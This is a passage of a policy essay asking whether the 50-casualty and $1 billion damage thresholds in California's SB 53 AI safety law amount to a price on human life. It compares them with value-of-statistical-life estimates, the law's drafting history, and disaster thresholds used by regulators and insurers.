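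The wording of a question can reverse which option most people choose. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, leaving 400 to die. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result, which catastrophe aversion favours, but 78% chose the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. When James Druckman later described both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain result.

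Most of the studies concerned fewer than 1,000 deaths. This seriously limits their relevance to the 200 million deaths Sunstein discusses, but matters much less for a threshold of 50.

Public acceptance of catastrophe isn't necessarily a good basis for policy. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that it may partly reflect "psychophysical numbing", in which each additional death makes less impression on people as the total rises. If so, giving the fiftieth death less weight than the first would write a failure of imagination into law. If people are instead motivated by fairness, their preference deserves more respect. Either way, the surveys don't support giving 50 deaths in one disaster more weight than 50 separate deaths.

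### Prices for different kinds of death

People might still pay more to prevent the kinds of death that disasters cause. *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) examined this with partial funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. The department often works backwards from a rule's cost to find how much the rule must reduce the risk of attack to be worthwhile. If saving lives were the only benefit, doubling the VSL would halve the reduction required.

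Robinson and colleagues took a VSL of $6.5 million in 2008 dollars from a study of wages and reviewed 15 surveys to see whether the figure should be higher for terrorism. Most of the surveys compared ordinary risks with ones that people dread more or feel less able to control.

Only one of these studies, by Kip Viscusi in 2009, covered terrorism. Viscusi reminded respondents of the death toll on 11 September 2001, then asked them to choose between policies that cost the same but prevented different numbers of deaths from terrorism or traffic accidents. He also asked similar questions comparing natural disasters with traffic accidents. From 1,108 responses, he found that people valued preventing a death from terrorism about as highly as preventing one from a traffic accident, and nearly twice as highly as preventing one from a natural disaster.

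This is hard to reconcile with a general premium for deaths that occur together. Terrorist attacks and natural disasters can both kill many people at once, yet terrorism deaths were valued no more highly than traffic deaths, and natural disaster deaths only about half as highly. The cause of death seems to matter more than whether people die together. Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities* reports Viscusi's explanation that people dread terrorism and can't control their exposure to it, but may think that victims of natural disasters chose to live somewhere dangerous. Traffic also poses a greater personal risk to most respondents, which may have raised the value they gave traffic deaths and hidden a modest premium for terrorism.

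Two surveys in the review produced much larger premiums. In Japan, Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues found that people valued preventing a death in a nuclear disaster 60 times as highly as preventing one from routine fossil fuel generation. Multiplying $14.2 million by 60 would give $852 million per death. Robinson and colleagues think respondents paid little attention to how unlikely the nuclear disaster was, which would inflate the value per expected death.

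The other outlier was a 2006 British survey by Susan Chilton and colleagues, which implied a factor of 8.7 for rail accidents and 5.8 for fires in public places. In 2002, Chilton and another team had put the premium for rail accidents and fires at no more than 20%. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because some respondents in the 2006 survey used simple rules of thumb that led to irrational answers. Jones-Lee and Loomes found a 50% premium for rail deaths over road deaths, but no premium for the scale of an accident.

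Three of the surveys dealt with ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probability itself. They suggest that people may pay up to about twice as much to reduce a risk when its probability is unclear. This is probably the most relevant premium for AI disasters, because there is no long record of them from which to estimate the odds. But a risk to one person can be as ambiguous as a risk to 50.

After setting aside the two outliers, Robinson and colleagues concluded that the value of preventing terrorism deaths might be higher than usual, but at most double. They would separately count the general fear that terrorism creates, since it may not rise in proportion to the risk of death.

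### How regulators limit large accidents

Safety regulators often control large accidents without putting a price on them. They draw an F–N curve, which shows how often accidents that kill N or more people are likely to happen, and compare it with a limit line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook, gives the general form:

yearly probability of N or more deaths ≤ C/N^α

C sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. With α = 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, which the textbook calls risk neutral. With α = 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which means the regulator is averse to large accidents.

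In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit came from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. After debate in Parliament and some improvements to the site, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, and HSE adopted that level as a general guide. HSE warns that the limit may not be valid for very different dangers, such as burst dams or crushes at sports grounds.

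A single point on a graph doesn't show whether a regulator is averse to catastrophe, because lines of any steepness can pass through it:

| Deaths in one accident | Highest tolerable frequency if α = 1 | Highest tolerable frequency if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1 in 500 a year | 1 in 50 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 a year | 1 in 500,000 a year |

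HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, used the neutral line, which counts each death equally however many people die in the same accident. It said inspectors should rely on the expected number of deaths because recent research had questioned explicitly giving extra weight to large accidents.

HSE can also give large accidents more weight when it judges whether a safety improvement is worth its cost. British law requires operators to make the improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The withdrawn guidance valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested upper limit of 10 for the ratio of cost to benefit. At that limit, an operator would have to spend up to £16.5 million for each expected death prevented. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that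 these judgements should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But the ratio also rises when one worker faces a high individual risk, so the factor of 10 can't all be counted as a premium for catastrophe.

The 50-death limit doesn't come from a VSL calculation. A 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of killing exactly 50 people is 0.01 expected deaths a year. At the British value of about £2 million per death, removing that risk would be worth only £20,000 a year, yet HSE would generally refuse to tolerate a higher risk whatever the benefits. The limit restricts how much danger a site may impose, while the VSL helps to decide which further improvements are worth their cost.

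Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that limit lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent results. Suppose a plant's only possible accident would kill 50 people and has a 1-in-4,000 chance of happening each year. The plant fails the test, with 0.0125 expected deaths a year. A second plant could have accidents that kill 1, 5, 50 or 500 people, and its risk is 2% below the neutral line at each of those sizes. It passes, although it has about 0.035 expected deaths a year, nearly three times as many. Evans and Verlander propose that regulators minimise the average harm from accidents instead. Regulators could still give large accidents extra weight, but they would have to choose the weight openly.

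### How far could a premium move the comparison?

The table shows what different weights would do to the VSL in a disaster with 50 deaths, using the formula d^γ.

| Weight of each death in the disaster | γ | Value per death | Value of 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| About half an ordinary death | 0.84 | $7.6 million | $380 million |
| The same as an ordinary death | 1 | $14.2 million | $710 million |
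| 41% more | 1.09 | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Twice as much | 1.18 | $28.4 million | $1.42 billion |
| 50 times as much | 2 | $710 million | $35.5 billion |

The lowest value of γ comes from a 2010 study in which Christoph Rheinberger asked people to choose between road safety policies. The accidents in the study involved far fewer deaths, so it is weak evidence about accidents that kill 50. The highest value would treat 50 deaths in one accident as equivalent to 2,500 separate ones. Apart from the flawed nuclear result, nothing in the surveys of fatal accidents comes close to justifying that.

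A γ of only 1.09 raises $14.2 million to $20 million, so a critic who relies on the gap between the two figures must also defend a γ very close to 1. On the evidence here, a value that close to 1 is the most defensible choice for deaths that merely happen together. But the factor of two that Robinson and colleagues allow for dread and ambiguity would raise the VSL to $28.4 million and make the threshold ratio look too low.

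Anyone who adds a premium for concentrated deaths should also consider one for concentrated damage. A town or company might survive $1 billion of losses spread over 20 years but be ruined by the same losses in a day. If deaths and damage each counted for 41% more when concentrated in one event, the premiums would cancel out, and the threshold ratio would still be 1.4 times the VSL.

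## Is the ratio in an AI threshold an exchange rate?

All of these adjustments change the VSL and leave the threshold ratio of $20 million per casualty alone, as if it were already an exchange rate. An exchange rate here is an amount of money that a decision-maker treats as equal in weight to one death. The VSL fits this definition, but the ratio does so only if legislators meant 50 casualties and $1 billion of damage to mark the same amount of harm.

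### A line and a rectangle

Imagine a graph with deaths along the bottom and property damage up the side, so that every possible incident is a point. An analyst who uses the US Department of Transportation's current VSL gives an incident with d deaths and D million dollars of damage a total harm, in millions of dollars, of:

harm = 14.2 × d + D

On a graph of damage against deaths, incidents with the same total harm lie on a straight line that slopes downwards. The line for $1 billion of harm runs from $1 billion of damage and no deaths to about 70 deaths and no damage. Its slope is the exchange rate, at which one death counts as much as $14.2 million of damage.

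Suppose for now that every casualty is a death. An incident then meets California's definition if it kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incidents that fall short fill a different shape, a rectangle 50 deaths wide and $1 billion tall.

| Incident | Harm at $14.2 million per death | Meets the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| 51 deaths, no damage | $724 million | Yes |
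| No deaths, $1.01 billion of damage | $1.01 billion | Yes |
| 40 deaths, $900 million of damage | $1.47 billion | No |
| 50 deaths, $1 billion of damage | $1.71 billion | No |

The incident with 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage is at the top right corner of the rectangle. It does more than twice as much harm as the one with 51 deaths and no damage, but it falls outside the definition.

Choosing a different VSL doesn't solve this. At $20 million per death, 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage are equally bad, so the corner, where both occur together, is twice as bad as either alone. At any other value, the corner is more than twice as bad as the milder of the two. So even a drafter who believed that a death was as bad as $20 million of damage would have written a test that misses some incidents, just short of the corner, with nearly twice the harm of others it catches.

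A test that matched this belief would add the two kinds of harm together. It would count an incident whenever:

d/50 + D/1,000 > 1

A law could divide deaths by 50 and damage by $1 billion, then count any incident where the two results add up to more than 1. An incident with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage would score 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, so it would count. One more death would always make up for $20 million less damage, so the ratio would be a true exchange rate. But California's legislators joined the two thresholds with "or", so deaths and damage can't be traded this way. An incident with exactly $1 billion of damage falls outside the definition whether it kills nobody or 50 people.

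An "or" test lets officials check each count separately and spares legislators from stating in a statute how many dollars of damage are as bad as a death. A company faces the same choice between separate limits and a combined total when it turns several risks into one judgement about a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods from other industries that add up risks with weights, or accept one risk in return for an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. It treats as an open question whether a single unacceptable risk should instead make the whole model unacceptable.

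Adding up risks requires exchange rates, but letting any one risk decide the matter does not. Ziosi and colleagues also note that physical, economic and rights-based harms may seem to have no common measure. A legislator who thought this about deaths and dollars would have good reason to choose an "or" test, and the ratio between the limits would have no meaning for that legislator.

### What 50 casualties amount to

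The rectangle is odder than it looks in the table, because its width is measured in casualties rather than deaths. The Department of Transportation's 2016 guidance compares injuries with deaths by giving each level of injury a weight, which analysts multiply by the VSL. The weights are 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.047 for a moderate one, 0.105 for a serious one, 0.266 for a severe one and 0.593 for a critical one.

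The weights come from research on quality-adjusted life years, a unit in which a year of poor health counts as a fraction of a year of perfect health. An injury's weight is the share of remaining quality-adjusted life that the average victim loses. The department would have preferred to use people's willingness to pay to avoid each level of injury, but most estimates cover only an average injury that makes someone miss a day of work. The weights are therefore a less direct measure than the VSL, but good enough to show the size of the problem.

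| If every casualty is | Weight | Harm of 51 casualties | $1 billion per death-equivalent in 50 casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury | 0.105 | $76 million | $190 million |
| A severe injury | 0.266 | $193 million | $75 million |
| A critical injury | 0.593 | $429 million | $34 million |
| A death | 1 | $724 million | $20 million |

So the ratio is at its lowest, $20 million per death, only if every casualty dies. Most disasters injure some people without killing them. If 11 people die and 40 are seriously injured, the 51 casualties are equivalent to 15.2 deaths, or $216 million of harm, and $1 billion of damage is $66 million per equivalent death. Anyone who takes the ratio as the legislature's price for a death has to explain why that price should more than triple when most of the victims survive.

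SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", and nothing ties the phrase to the department's scale. If a court accepted moderate injuries as serious, 51 of them would be valued at only $34 million.

Counting serious injuries the same as deaths also produces an anomaly unrelated to the VSL. An incident that seriously injures 51 people meets the definition, but one that kills 50 does not, even though the 50 deaths are more than nine times as bad by the department's weights.

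The department itself sometimes divides dollars by deaths. To judge a safety measure, analysts can convert injuries into equivalent deaths, add the actual deaths, and divide the measure's cost by the total. The guidance calls the result a "break-even" VSL, the value at which the measure would just be worth its cost. A rule that cost $1 billion and prevented the equivalent of 50 deaths would have a break-even VSL of $20 million, and an analyst could fairly object that this is rather high.

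The threshold ratio uses the same arithmetic, but nobody is spending the $1 billion to prevent the 50 casualties. The damage and the casualties are both harms, and they may not occur in the same incident. The department also warns that its values "do not establish a threshold dividing justifiable from unjustifiable actions", even for the spending decisions they are meant for.

### What $1 billion of damage leaves out

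The damage half of the ratio covers less than economists would count as loss. Department of Transportation analysts add the value of preventing deaths and injuries to any other economic benefits that the VSL doesn't cover. SB 53's damage test covers only damage to or loss of property. It leaves out falls in equity value, medical treatment, the cost of evacuations and emergency services, and harm to wildlife or air that nobody owns. It probably also leaves out wages and sales lost while an undamaged port or power grid is out of action.

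Suppose a cyberattack closes a large port for three weeks. Repairs cost $150 million, and the region loses $2.5 billion of output because goods can't move. An economist would put the loss at $2.65 billion. Under the damage test, probably only the $150 million in repairs would count, which is far below the limit.

These omissions affect what the ratio could mean. If every dollar of property damage typically came with 50 cents of losses that the test doesn't count, an incident at the damage limit would cost $1.5 billion, and the ratio would be $30 million per casualty. Theft has the opposite effect. If an AI system stole $1 billion from banks, the banks would lose $1 billion of property, but someone else would have the money, so economists would usually count a much smaller loss to society as a whole.

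The threshold ratio is in dollars of property damage per person killed or seriously injured, while the value of a statistical life is in dollars per expected death. There is no standard way to convert the first into the second, and a drafter who wanted to set a rate between lives and money would have had to work out how to do so.

### How 100 people became 50

The wording isn't conclusive, because legislators might have had a rough equivalence in mind and written it down badly. The drafting history is a better guide to what they intended.

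It begins with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the same California senator, Scott Wiener. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood that June, defines critical harm from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and from serious crimes that a model commits autonomously as "mass casualties" or at least $500 million of damage. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, only mass casualties counted.

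This bill has no ratio, because it gives no number of casualties. A reader who assumed that the drafters used today's VSL could work back from $500 million and conclude that "mass casualties" meant 35 people, but nothing in the bill supports that. The weapons clause also suggests that the bill sets no exchange rate. If $500 million of damage were equivalent to mass casualties, that much damage should count whatever causes it, including a radiological weapon that contaminates a business district without killing many people.

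However, the definition also included other grave harms "of comparable severity to the listed harms", so the drafters thought that harms of different kinds could be compared. A lawyer could argue from this that they considered mass casualties and $500 million of damage roughly equal in severity. But the clause could also be read to cover a harm as severe as any one item on the list, which doesn't require the items to be equal to each other.

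Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting. He did not object that its harm thresholds were too high or too low.

Wiener later introduced SB 53, which replaced the ban with duties to disclose. In the committee's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the casualty threshold is more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and the damage threshold is more than $1 billion "in damage to rights in money or property". The ratio at that point was $10 million per casualty.

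The July analysis also gives a reason for the numbers. After his veto, Newsom appointed a working group, which urged policymakers to focus on risks beyond those that earlier technologies already posed. The bill followed that advice, and the committee wrote that the "high threshold" would ensure that "only the most dire situations are captured". This is a reason to set both limits high, but it doesn't favour 100 people over 50 or 200, and it has nothing to do with what a life is worth in dollars.

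By September the casualty number had fallen to 50, while the $1 billion stayed the same. The committee's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the amendments since July and describes them as a response to opponents' concerns. Nearly all of them made the bill weaker or narrower. Wiener dropped the requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue at which the heaviest duties begin from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But halving the casualty number broadened the bill, and the committee neither listed nor explained this change. It may have been a trade for the other concessions, but that is a guess.

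New York did the same. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. The state amended the law in 2026 and replaced the 100 with California's 50.

| Text | Casualty test | Damage test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | None |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | At least 100 people | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
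| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 people | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | $20 million |

California's legislators seem to have been adjusting how many kinds of incident the bill would cover, and to have moved one limit without thinking about its relation to the other. If they had wanted to keep a rate of $10 million per casualty, they would have halved the damage limit too. This explanation is much simpler than treating the ratio as a price, which would mean that they undervalued deaths in July, overvalued them in September, and doubled the price of a casualty in the same weeks that they cut the maximum penalty by 90%.

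Other changes to the definition support this. The July text counted casualties from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the September text counts only those from a single incident. If one group killed 20 people in each of six linked attacks, the 120 deaths would have met the July test but not the September one. The damage test also narrowed, from rights in money or property to property alone. The $1 billion figure stayed the same, but fewer kinds of damage count toward it, so comparing the two ratios gives a poor idea of how the definition changed.

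The opening summaries of both of the committee's analyses shorten "death or serious injury" to "deaths". Under the department's injury weights, that slip can change the calculated harm of the smallest qualifying incident by a factor of almost ten. People setting a price per casualty would probably have been more careful to distinguish deaths from serious injuries.

Opponents don't seem to have read the ratio as a price on life either. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted a letter from business groups. The groups complained about trade secrets, whistleblower rules, penalties and the focus on large companies, but not about the 50 people or the $1 billion. Anthropic, which supported the bill, described its subject as "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages".

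The ratio's closeness to the VSL doesn't show that legislators used the VSL to set it. Legislators like round numbers, and the two ratios they tried are almost equally far from $14.2 million in proportional terms. The VSL is 1.42 times $10 million, and $20 million is 1.41 times the VSL. Someone aiming for the VSL with round numbers could have chosen either ratio, and so could someone who had never heard of the VSL.

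The fact that several legislatures now use the same ratio adds little evidence that it is an exchange rate. Governor Kathy Hochul presented New York's law as building on California's framework, and the federal FRONTIER Act borrows California's wording. The shared $20 million figure looks like one decision that others copied, not several independent judgements about the worth of a life.

### Company thresholds

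AI companies also set their own thresholds, with much vaguer numbers. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm many people. The April 2025 version replaced "many" with "thousands".

OpenAI's "thousands" of casualties and "hundreds of billions" of dollars are more plausibly two ways of describing an enormous disaster than an exchange rate. If "thousands" means anything from 2,000 to 9,000 people, and "hundreds of billions" means anything from $200 billion to $900 billion, the ratio could be anywhere from $22 million to $450 million per casualty. As an exchange rate, that would mean OpenAI values a casualty at anything from slightly more than California's legislators do to more than 20 times as much. It is hard to believe that anyone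 at the company meant this.

These thresholds also serve a different purpose from a price. OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm to choose which capabilities to track, such as help with biological weapons. It then describes levels of each capability and decides which safeguards a model needs at each level. Ziosi and colleagues report that most frontier AI companies rely on such capability levels, and that some link them to general scenarios of harm. The researchers argue that this approach shows a disaster is possible but often neglects how likely it is in practice, which also depends on factors such as who wants to carry out an attack. A sum of money can't serve as a VSL if nobody multiplies it by a probability.

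### A limit on risk or a trigger for duties

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability and compute thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, and reaching it triggers extra safety measures. A compute threshold, like the 10^26 operations in SB 53, is a first filter that picks out models for closer attention.

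Like a risk threshold, California's definition of catastrophic risk specifies how severe the harm must be, but its only limit on likelihood is the phrase "foreseeable and material". A company that finds such a risk must assess and disclose it, but doesn't have to withdraw its model. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion belong to the step of choosing which harms to consider, which Koessler and colleagues separate from the later decision about how much risk to accept.

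The difference matters because a limit on acceptable risk can imply an exchange rate even if nobody intends one. Suppose a regulator allowed each model a yearly chance of at most 1 in 1,000 of killing 50 people, and the same chance of destroying $1 billion of property. The regulator would tolerate up to 0.05 expected deaths or $1 million of expected damage per model each year, which is $20 million per expected death.

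A regulator that was stricter about deaths might allow only a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 50 people, but still a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion in damage. The limits would then be 0.005 expected deaths and $1 million of expected damage, or $200 million per expected death, although dividing $1 billion by 50 still gives $20 million. The exchange rate therefore depends on the probabilities as well as the sizes of the two harms, and California's law leaves the probabilities to whoever interprets the word "material".

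Even when limits are stated with probabilities, setting equal limits for two harms need not mean that the regulator considers them equally bad. Koessler and colleagues note that a regulator may also consider how much a risk costs to reduce and what benefits come with it. If large cyber losses were very expensive to prevent and mass poisonings were cheap to prevent, a regulator could sensibly set a looser limit for the cyber losses, whatever it thought a life was worth. A deliberate exchange rate is usually easy to recognise. Maritime regulators, for instance, used airlines' revenues to estimate how much benefit to society should outweigh the risk of one death.

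### What a critic can say without knowing the intent

The thresholds can still be criticised. The law attaches the same duties to very different harms, and none to some harms that seem worse. Companies have limited staff and money for safety work, so a definition that leads them to work on one danger instead of another affects what they protect, even if legislators never meant to put a price on those harms.

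Koessler and colleagues make a similar case for stating risks in common units. A company that sets its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons separately may unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other, and spend its safety budget badly. They add that the company could avoid this by estimating the risks consistently, without setting any thresholds. They also point out that companies already make unstated judgements about the value of a human life whenever they decide to develop or release a model. A critic can therefore use the VSL to look for inconsistencies in the law without claiming that the ratio was meant as a price.

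The strength of the criticism depends on which inconsistency the critic chooses. The most obvious complaint is that the law covers 51 deaths, valued at $724 million, but not $900 million of property damage. This complaint fails if a death is valued at more than $17.6 million, which is only 24% above the department's VSL and well below the high value that the Department of Health and Human Services uses. At twice the VSL, the upper end of the premium that Robinson and colleagues allowed for terrorism, the law would instead leave out incidents with 36 to 50 deaths, even though each would be worse than $1 billion of damage.

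The complaint about mixed incidents is much stronger. An incident with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage is worse than 51 deaths alone unless a death is worth more than about $82 million, and worse than a loss of just over $1 billion unless a death is worth less than about $2.5 million. Every official VSL discussed so far, including the British one, lies between those two figures, so critics can use any of them and still conclude that the law gets this case wrong. The complaint that 51 serious injuries count while 50 deaths don't is stronger still, because it assumes only that a death is worse than a serious injury.

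The gap for mixed incidents probably matters less when a company assesses a risk in advance than when officials assess an incident afterwards. If a developer expects an attack to kill 40 people on average, there would be about a 5% chance of more than 50 deaths even if each death were independent of the others, and the toll of a real attack is far less predictable than that. Many dangers near the corner of the rectangle would therefore count as catastrophic risks anyway, if the chance of exceeding a limit is large enough to be material. After an incident the toll is known, and 40 deaths with $900 million of damage is below both limits.

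Legislators could close the gap by weighting injuries less than deaths and adding casualties and damage into a single score. But they would then have to specify in the statute the amount of damage that counts the same as one death. If they chose $20 million, that figure would be an exchange rate, and they would have to explain why it should be higher than the $14.2 million the Department of Transportation uses.

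## Do disaster thresholds in other fields follow the value of a statistical life?

Safety regulators, civil protection officials and insurers also set thresholds that pair a number of casualties with a sum of money. If they chose those pairs by pricing lives, the money divided by the deaths should roughly equal the VSL of the place and time. Most of the ratios are far from it. But a Swiss government office that did start from a VSL has a ratio about a third below its own official figure, so distance from the VSL is by itself only weak evidence that a threshold wasn't based on one.

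### Four pairs of limits

The lowest limits are in the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III. It requires member states to notify the European Commission of an industrial accident that causes at least one death, €2 million of property damage inside the plant, or €500,000 of property damage outside it.

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) scores possible national emergencies, from dam collapses to cyberattacks, on a five-level scale. Level 3 covers 41 to 200 deaths, or costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. The government published the *National Risk Register 2026* in July 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the same level 3 figures as the 2023 edition.

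The reinsurer Swiss Re (2026) keeps a worldwide record of catastrophes for its *sigma* reports. An event in 2025 qualified if at least 20 people died or went missing, or if total economic losses reached $136.3 million. Swiss Re counted 280 catastrophes that year.

The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) sorts the harm from possible disasters into eight classes. The lowest class ends at 10 deaths or CHF 50 million of damage.

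In the table, each UK level starts at the smallest sum that fits its description, so "tens of millions" starts at £10 million.

| Threshold | Deaths | Money | Money per death | Official VSL | Ratio as a multiple of the VSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III, damage outside the plant | 1 | €0.5 million | €0.5 million | €3.6 million | 0.1 |
| Seveso III, damage inside the plant | 1 | €2 million | €2 million | €3.6 million | 0.6 |
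| UK register, level 1 | 1 | £1 million | £1 million | £2 million | 0.5 |
| UK register, level 2 | 9 | £10 million | £1.1 million | £2 million | 0.6 |
| UK register, level 3 | 41 | £100 million | £2.4 million | £2 million | 1.2 |
| UK register, level 4 | 201 | £1 billion | £5 million | £2 million | 2.5 |
| UK register, level 5 | 1,001 | £10 billion | £10 million | £2 million | 5 |
| Swiss Re, 2025 | 20 | $136.3 million | $6.8 million | $14.2 million | 0.5 |
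| Swiss civil protection, top of lowest class | 10 | CHF 50 million | CHF 5 million | CHF 7.4 million | 0.7 |

The multiples range from about one-seventh to five. Some VSLs are in prices from a few years before or after the limits, but inflation over those years is far too small to explain this range.

Swiss Re's row depends heavily on the choice of VSL because Swiss Re records disasters worldwide. Its figure of $6.8 million is about half the US Department of Transportation's, but close to the OECD's average estimate for rich countries ($7.1 million to $8.5 million) and nearly seven times the average for poorer countries.

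### A price should stay the same

From level 2 of the UK register upwards, each step multiplies the deaths by about five and the money by ten, so the ratio of money to deaths roughly doubles each time and reaches £10 million at the top. The ratio passes the official British VSL along the way, and at level 3 it is within about a quarter of it. That match alone doesn't show that officials priced lives at roughly the government's usual rate.

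The UK government says it made its scales non-linear so that very large and very small risks would fit on the same chart. This is a simpler explanation than the one a defender of the pricing theory could offer, that officials gave extra weight to deaths in large disasters. That would take much more catastrophe aversion than the survey evidence supports. In the formula d^γ, γ must be about 1.43 for the harm to rise tenfold whenever deaths rise fivefold, and each death in a 50-death disaster would then count for more than five ordinary deaths.

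Swiss Re counts an event as a disaster if it causes at least 20 deaths or if insured losses reach $27.4 million for shipping, $54.9 million for aviation or $68.1 million for anything else. Dividing these loss limits by 20 gives $1.4 million, $2.7 million and $3.4 million per death. If these figures were values of a statistical life, a passenger's life would be valued half as much in a shipping disaster as in a plane crash. The limits much more likely reflect the usual size of insurance claims in each business.

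Swiss Re's ratio also rose from $4.3 million in 2010 to $4.9 million in 2015. The limit for total losses increased from $86.5 million to $97.7 million, according to Swiss Re (2016), while the limit of 20 deaths stayed the same. Swiss Re uses the US consumer price index to convert every past loss in its record to current dollars. Raising the limit in the same way keeps old and new events comparable, whatever a life is worth, although someone who wanted to hold a price on life steady would also raise it with inflation.

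If a death is equated with the Seveso III damage limit for the same place, a neighbour's life is worth €500,000 and a worker's €2 million. But the directive's injury limits suggest that neighbours have priority, since one neighbour in hospital for 24 hours is enough to require notification, compared with six workers. Legislators probably set a lower damage limit outside the plant because they were more concerned about harm to the public than about a company's losses on its own site.

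Another definition ties the damage threshold to the size of the economy. A presentation from EIOPA (2015), the EU's insurance regulator, describes a scheme in which a disaster is "significant" if it kills at least 100 people, causes damage of at least 1% of gross national product (GNP), or affects at least 1% of the population. In a country with a GNP of $10 billion, dividing the damage threshold by the death threshold gives $1 million per death. In one with a GNP of $30 trillion, roughly that of the United States, it gives $3 billion. The VSL rises with income per person, but not just because a country has more people.

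### Injuries and evacuations

All four bodies set a separate limit for injuries, whereas California's law adds injuries and deaths together. If the limits for deaths and damage are prices, the limits for injuries should be prices too, but the value of an injury relative to a death varies widely. Swiss Re's criteria set the limit at 20 dead or 50 injured, so an injury is worth 40% of a death. In the UK register, a casualty, which can mean an illness or a mental health problem, is worth about half a death. The Swiss office values even a life-threatening injury at only a tenth of the CHF 5 million it uses for a death in its classes.

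Seveso III also requires a member state to notify an accident that forces people to leave or stay indoors for more than two hours, if the number of people multiplied by the hours is at least 500. Keeping 200 people inside for two and a half hours meets the limit, and one death is also enough to require notification, although the two are clearly not equally bad. Dividing the €500,000 damage limit by 500 gives €1,000 for each hour that each person spends away from home or shut inside, whereas the Swiss office, which does price evacuations, uses CHF 250 for a whole day.

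### What the limits are for

A member state that notifies an accident under Seveso III is mainly passing on information. The European Union also asks for notification of accidents and near misses below all the limits if they are of "particular technical interest" for preventing others. Engineers can learn as much from an explosion that hurts nobody as from a fatal one, so the limits need only pick out accidents that are probably worth studying. The directive's general definition of a "major accident" requires "serious danger to human health or the environment" and contains no numbers. The annex with the limits gives no reason for listing €2 million in damage alongside one death.

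British officials use their scales to plan for emergencies. A description of an earlier version of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), comes closest to explaining the pairs of casualty and damage thresholds. The Cabinet Office drew up the scales with other departments and designed the criteria to "broadly correspond to the planning assumptions" that responders use. Officials score the number of deaths, how hard it would be to manage the bodies, and how many people would need temporary shelter. On this account, a disaster with 1,000 deaths belongs in a different level from one with 200 because it needs a different response. But the register is the public version of a classified assessment, which may contain more about how officials chose the sums.

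In one respect, the UK scales resemble an exchange rate more than California's thresholds do. Officials score each kind of harm and then combine the scores, so a higher score for cost can offset a lower one for deaths. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the purpose as comparing threats and setting priorities, and a bad trade-off between scores could distort those priorities. But officials trade off levels rather than pounds, and the number of pounds per death that a level implies changes tenfold between the bottom of the scale and the top.

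Swiss Re uses its limits only to decide which events to record. Other disaster databases have no monetary threshold. EM-DAT, a widely used international database, includes an event if at least 10 people die, at least 100 are affected, or a government declares an emergency or appeals for international help. Its compilers could write a rule for leaving out small events without considering what a death is worth in dollars.

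### A scale that does price lives

The Federal Office for Civil Protection wanted to compare earthquakes, power shortages, animal diseases and terrorist attacks on one chart. It measures their effects with 12 indicators, including deaths, damaged ecosystems and lost public confidence in government, and converts them all into Swiss francs so it can add them up. For harms it can count, it sets a price per unit, which is roughly what society would be willing to spend to avoid one more unit of harm.

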